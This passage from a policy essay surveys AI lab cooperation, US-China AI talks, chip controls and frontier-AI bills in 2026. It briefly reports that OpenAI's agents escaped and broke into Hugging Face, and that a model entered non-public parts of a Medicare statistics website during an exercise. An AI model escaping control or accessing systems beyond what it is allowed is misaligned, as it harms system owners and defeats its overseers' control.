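Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Hassabis had publicly proposed one on 14 July, a week before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, according to 金融界's Chinese-language report *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

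Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which polices American brokers. Most brokers that deal with the public have to join FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. A government agency supervises it.

The labs also wanted government oversight at first. That plan stalled when a draft White House order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The labs now hope to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

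The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting accidents. It would also set qualifications for auditors and spell out what the labs' existing voluntary promises require. Its founders have not decided whether it should test models itself. They also have not said how it could punish a lab, so for now it looks more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme than like INPO, which had the backing of an insurer and a regulator.

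Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines and said the three labs did not need an exemption from competition law, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Amodei had just asked for such exemptions. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the talks were about testing and reporting rather than delaying models, since delays would be much riskier under competition law.

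### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before telling the public. By 4 December the National Security Agency had responded by urging immediate upgrades to cryptography standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). On 5 December the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both also moved up their own switch to quantum-resistant standards to the first half of 2027.

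Two rivals had to agree on what to reveal and what to hide. If their discoveries overlapped, secrecy would have been of little use unless both companies kept it. The statement came before anyone was known to have exploited the weaknesses, so it was a response to a new capability rather than to an accident. It fits Sutskever's prediction better than anything else the labs did in 2026.

The New York Times reported that month that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause, but they said they had restricted access to the findings.

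If both companies agreed, this would be a narrow, checked limit on capability. Neither would have to worry that the other was pulling ahead in this field, and the agency could watch both. But a pause by two American companies would not stop Google or a Chinese lab from finding the same weaknesses.

### What triggered each step

| Step | Level of cooperation | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Talk, then shared safety information | Capability and political pressure |
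| Tests of each other's models, 2025 | Shared safety information | No obvious shock |
| Early access to Mythos, April 2026 | Shared safety information | Capability |
| Anthropic's conditional offer, June 2026 | Talk about checked limits | Capability |
| OpenAI's training pause, July 2026 | None, because one lab acted alone | Accident |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Talk about checked limits | Accident, after months of rapid progress |
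| "An Alien Mind", September 2026 | None, a warning from one scientist | Capability and the July accident |
| Pledges to admit evaluators, September 2026 | A common standard, if both labs keep to it | Capability, accident and resignations |
| Planned standards body | Common standards | Capability, then political deadlock |
| Cryptography statement, December 2026 | Shared safety information | Capability |

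Growing capability appears in most rows, which supports Sutskever's view. Anthropic made its offer and Hassabis proposed a standards body before OpenAI's disclosure in July, although both steps look like responses to the accident. But the accident led to the only pause in training, and more than a thousand people signed a statement within a week of it.

The two causes are hard to separate because the Hugging Face break-in, unlike the accident at Three Mile Island, revealed both a failure of control and a new ability. A weaker model could not have broken into another company. Future AI accidents will probably do the same.

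Political pressure mattered too. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 relays a report that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did more. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the administration had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Some cooperation that looks voluntary in 2027 may therefore be compliance with government demands.

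### Has any lab waited for a rival?

Labs delayed or withheld several models in 2026, but not because of a deal with each other. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos because of what it could do. The US government later forced Anthropic to suspend two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI paused its training after its own accident.

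The labs' public behaviour looks like an ordinary product race. Google had released Gemini 4 by late October, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. A secret agreement is possible, since competition law gives labs a reason to hide one, but labs that had accepted such a sacrifice would also have good reason to tell governments about it.

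*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a human professional. This was a large improvement over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both from September, which scored about 21%. One benchmark can't measure the speed of the whole field, but these scores give no sign that labs slowed down after their leaders called for it.

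The labs might answer that they never promised to slow down alone, and that if one lab did, a less careful one would just take the lead. This position is consistent, and Gan's model of three racing labs supports part of it. It also means that the labs' calls for a slowdown can't count as restraint until someone organises a joint one.

The closest the labs have come to agreeing on a slowdown is a public argument about how to measure one. Pachocki and Kaplan each published figures about their companies' training that rivals would once have struggled to obtain. OpenAI's 30 November call for shared limits still did not specify the first limit.

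### Safety rules that keep competitors out

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He was warning of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them in their own favor. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to the biggest labs writing them.

Even sensible rules can protect large companies from competition. If testing and auditing a model cost $50 million, that would be 0.25% of revenue for a lab with $20 billion in revenue, but 25% for a start-up with $200 million. The start-up might give up even if its model was safe.

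The planned standards body could be open to this objection. It would decide which models count as frontier models, and Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of its money. 李's account suggests that Meta and many makers of open models, which anyone can download and change, would escape the first round of evaluations. The founders would therefore bear more of the burden at first, but their rivals could later have to follow standards they had no part in writing.

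Altman replied at the UN that standards should not lock in established companies and should support developers of both open and closed models. Amodei's June proposal would exempt models below a computing-power threshold. It would also limit the government's blocking power to four kinds of risk and include protections against political favouritism. Exempting small models addresses much of Gomez's objection about cost, but not his question about who writes the rules.

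The labs also face the opposite accusation, that they praise rules in public but fight them in private. Alex Bores, a member of the New York state assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Lehane said OpenAI would support federal bills on catastrophic risk, "whatever we can get through". Dean Ball, who leads strategic planning at OpenAI, admitted that the company still had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public and said it was working on one.

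Both accusations could be true if labs like only the rules they write themselves. OpenAI's opposition to state audits is therefore stronger evidence about its intentions than its support for a body it would help run. A lab that wanted outside restraint would have little reason to fight an auditor with legal powers, unless it thought the particular bill was badly written.

Other critics dismiss the warnings as hype from companies that are about to sell shares. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, called the predictions of doom irresponsible and unscientific. Huang has an interest too, since a slowdown would reduce demand for chips. Warnings can make a product sound impressive, but a company using them just to boost sales would be unlikely to ask for the government to have the power to block that product. Coxon and Benton are even harder to accuse of marketing,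 because they gave up jobs at Anthropic, which was preparing to list on the stock market.

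## What governments have done, 2023 to 2026

Sutskever predicted that governments would want "to do something" once AI became visibly powerful, and they have acted. In 2026 the US government began holding back new models, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. But the two countries have not agreed to limit or slow AI, or published any rules for sending a warning. The US tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China three days before the two presidents met in November.

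### From Bletchley to "winning the race"

Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to set out which risks would stop them from developing or releasing a model.

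American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done.

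In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before their new talks. Both countries probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither is known to have planned to let a machine make that decision. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US presidency changed hands two months later.

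On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden order that had required labs to report the safety tests of their most powerful models. A new order that week made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". At a summit in Paris in February, the United States refused to sign the joint statement, which China signed. Vice-President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In July the administration titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

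AI had improved a great deal since Bletchley, so this period counts against Sutskever's prediction. The American government removed rules and gave international competition as one reason, but it did so just after an election, and a different president might have kept them.

### Washington starts holding back models

American practice changed again after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, its model for finding and exploiting security flaws. Within months, the government forced Anthropic to suspend two newer models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that AI chief executives and the administration discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards in June.

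This is some of the best evidence for the prediction's claim about governments, because an administration that disliked regulation began to block products after seeing what one of them could do. But fear of the rival could also have led it to block them, since a foreign enemy could do harm with a model that breaks into computers. Holding back a release also doesn't stop a lab from using the model internally or building the next one.

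The Trump administration refused to slow AI development. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland that month, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely until something went badly wrong.

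Trump's tone then softened. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, October 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). Trump now seems to accept that AI is dangerous, but still judges safety measures mainly by how they would affect the American lead.

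### The argument that China won't pause

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the American side in talks with China on AI. In June he told an audience in New York that the "biggest risk" with AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). A week later Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said the United States could not halt AI development without losing its edge to China.

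This argument depends partly on the prediction that China would keep going if the United States stopped, but mostly on the judgement that coming second would be unbearable. If nothing else matters once China is ahead, almost no danger from AI itself can justify slowing down. In the race models, an infinite loss from coming second likewise outweighs any finite disaster.

The prediction is probably right about an American pause that required nothing of China. In mid-September China's foreign ministry rejected the American labs' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", according to Curi and Caputo. But Amodei and other lab leaders want foreign labs to slow down too. China's unwillingness to pause alone is a good reason for the United States not to pause alone, but a poor reason to refuse a joint limit that both sides could check. Washington has not publicly proposed such a limit,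 so nobody knows how Beijing would respond.

The United States could also slow down somewhat without losing its lead. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and Chinese labs keep up their current pace. If the Americans worked at half speed, their lead would last 16 months, and they would gain eight extra months for safety work. Amodei wants one or two extra years, which would require a bigger lead or Chinese cooperation. Chinese labs might catch up faster by copying American methods.

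In the June speech, Bessent also said that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead, according to 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a Chinese report whose headline accuses Bessent of talking wildly. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators instead thought the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. If each side believes that the other agreed to talk out of weakness, each will expect the other to make the concessions.

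History gives Bessent only limited support. A country that is behind has a reason to want limits on the leader, but the leader has less reason to accept them. The United States and the Soviet Union reached no deal in 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons, and they limited their long-range missiles only after the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Washington

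Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The agreement came about a month after the Mythos announcement and two months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. Quartz (2026) noted that these would be the first official AI talks between the two countries under Trump.

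Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington and discussed AI alongside trade and rare earths. Bessent had said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" and expected to cover both closed models and models that anyone can download. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

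Xi visited Washington from 24 September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments announced at the end of the visit that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, hold another dialogue on AI in November and sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. According to the White House's account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry still called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

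Bessent described the plans in more detail in a speech on 10 November. The talks were meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The first aim comes from fear of the technology, but the second would make sense even to a government that thought AI itself was harmless, because one side could still mistake an accident for an attack.

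Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). If they do, they will go beyond talks and share safety information. China's foreign ministry did not mention testing in its public summary.

### An alert channel without published rules

The November dialogue may not have taken place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and talked about AI. Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count it as the promised exchange. By early December there seemed to be no public report of a separate session.

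The governments have not said who staffs the alert channel, which incidents they must report or what the other side should do after an alert. They may have settled some of this in private. But on 3 October, a week after the summit, Bessent was still describing a warning system that the United States would propose to China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

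EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The 1963 hotline had no list of reportable events either, but both leaders could recognise a nuclear crisis, whereas an AI incident may be invisible outside the lab where it starts.

Some incidents would be hard to classify. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI exercise, a model entered non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the website had belonged to the Chinese government, Chinese officials might have treated the incident as an intrusion by an American AI into a state computer, even if American officials considered it a minor error.

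Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI in a power company's network and put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%. They expect Washington to send an alert 90% of the time after an accident, and 30% of the time after an attack, as a cover story. If an alert arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 8\%$$

If no alert arrives, it rises to

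$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 64\%$$

The alert is useful even though the Chinese officials don't fully trust it. But once they expect one, they will be alarmed if it doesn't come. Washington might not have sent one only because the lab hadn't told it anything or, like OpenAI in July, didn't yet know that its AI was responsible.

The channel therefore depends on how quickly labs report to their own governments. California gives labs 15 days to report a serious incident, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both deadlines are too long for a crisis in which leaders have only hours to decide how to respond.

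### Human control over military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and another that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

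These promises are very different, because the second would let an officer order an operation and then leave AI to choose every target. The word "involved" is also vague. If a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and one officer working around the clock has to approve them all, the officer has about 86 seconds for each.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding goes further than the Lima statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but it would be harder to check than almost any earlier arms agreement. Satellite images can't show whether a person or a program chose a target, and an army could change the software minutes after an inspector left.

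Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That may be true of starting a war, since neither president would want a machine to make that decision, but it is less true once a war has begun. If one side's drones wait 30 seconds for human approval and the other side's don't, the slower side will be tempted to stop waiting. Even if neither army wants to cheat first, each has reason to prepare for the other to cheat.

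The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. An internal memo dated 30 November, 11 days after the Shenzhen meeting, sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). The plan doesn't clearly break the understanding, since a human commander could still decide when to send the drones. China is preparing for similar wars. Its government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon.

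### Chip controls and China's own programme

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Trump later loosened the rules to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, with a licence. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them again. Its new restrictions also cover chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power.

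These controls could in theory make an American slowdown easier, because a rival with fewer chips takes longer to catch up. They also give China a strong reason to make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while building up their own industry, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If China eventually relies on chips made and sold domestically, inspectors will find it much harder to count them, and a future cap on AI will be harder to check.

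Brookings lists how the dialogue relates to the chip controls among the issues the two governments need to settle. The United States could offer China more chips in return for inspections. But if the deal collapsed, China would keep the chips and the United States could no longer see how China was using them.

China also restricts exports. In June it barred exporters from supplying ten American companies and organisations with goods that have both military and civilian uses. The ten included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths. 观察者网 reports that China also banned 46 American companies from government contracts after the Pentagon labelled Chinese technology firms as linked to the military.

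China's AI programme is large, but its public goals differ from those of the leading American labs. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. The government also put 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) into a chip investment fund set up in 2024. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones.

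Many analysts think Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching superintelligence first. If they are right, American officials are racing partly against an imagined opponent, as they did during the missile gap. But Chinese labs build very capable models, and China's leaders could change priorities if they came to believe an American lead would be permanent.

China began regulating chatbots before the United States did. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register many AI services before offering them to the public. The rules cover privacy and discrimination and require models to stay within the government's political limits, so they are weak evidence that Beijing fears losing control of AI.

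### How Chinese officials and experts describe the talks

Xi said in Washington that both countries had a responsibility to ensure "that the development of AI is always under human control". Chinese officials have generally welcomed dialogue but opposed a slowdown. On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was ready to keep talking to the United States about AI and wanted the United Nations at the centre of global rules, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

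On 16 November a reporter asked Guo's colleague Mao Ning about an AI supply chain agreement the United States had signed with nine other countries. Mao called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups, as 曾 (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. China's leaders have good reason to prefer the UN, where they have a veto in the Security Council, to a group of American allies.

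Chinese commentators are suspicious even of American calls for caution, much as Moscow was of the Baruch Plan. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, experts argue that Amodei and the politicians who rejected a pause share the aim of containing China. Qi describes Amodei's essay as an attempt to protect the American lead. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei warned that there would be a serious national security risk if Chinese companies pulled ahead.

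Some Chinese experts are more optimistic. In May Fudan University (2026) published an analysis that called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and credited the Beijing meeting with making the discussion more practical. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September agreements put more weight on regular contact between the two countries' officials and armed forces. Wang thought this could keep the relationship stable for longer than friendship between two presidents would.

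### Real progress or empty promises?

The optimists' best argument is that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. The United States once took this approach with locks for nuclear weapons.

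Sceptics note that the governments have promised little. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a tool of competition. Kreps thinks this "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Bessent himself warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

More senior officials lead the new talks than led the ones that lapsed in 2025. Bessent and He Lifeng handle both trade and AI, so they can exchange concessions in one for concessions in the other, which the technical experts and diplomats in Geneva could not do. But a tariff dispute could also interrupt the safety talks.

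The sceptics are right that the agreements are weak evidence for Sutskever's prediction, because even rivals who intend to keep racing want to avoid an accidental war. An actual alert would be much better evidence, especially if one government reported an embarrassing failure that the other hadn't noticed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December in Miami, where they could publish a threshold or name the officials in charge.

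### Paris, the United Nations and Manchester

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

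On 21 November 2026 a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. American diplomats were therefore still resisting a treaty on the subject two days after Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

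On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He cannot require any country to accept it.

A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would promise human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact does not yet bind anyone, but Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026).

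None of these steps has reached the fourth level, checked limits on capability:

| Step | Level so far | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Talk | Any duty to act |
| Companies' promises in Seoul, 2024 | Common standards, but voluntary | Outside enforcement |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Talk | A way to check it |
| American holds on new models, 2026 | None, because one country acted alone | A matching Chinese rule |
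| US-China incident channel | Crisis channel | Public thresholds and a first alert |
| US-China dialogue | Talk | An exchange of testing methods |
| Shenzhen understanding | Talk | Definitions and a way to check it |
| Paris Call | Shared safety information, on paper | American and Chinese signatures, and deadlines |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Talk about common standards | An agreed text |
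| Guterres's framework and the Manchester Compact | Talk | Countries that agree to them |

### Bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the labs and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

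A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

Congress has passed none of these bills, so for now the binding American laws on frontier AI come from the states. California requires labs to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These laws set common standards, but they do not apply to labs that operate only in China.

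The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing AI development without banning it, because it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A president would probably need such a law to negotiate a limit with China, even though it might look like the United States restricting itself. The government has shown that it can hold back a finished model, but to keep a promise about training, it would also have to control what the labs do before a model is finished.
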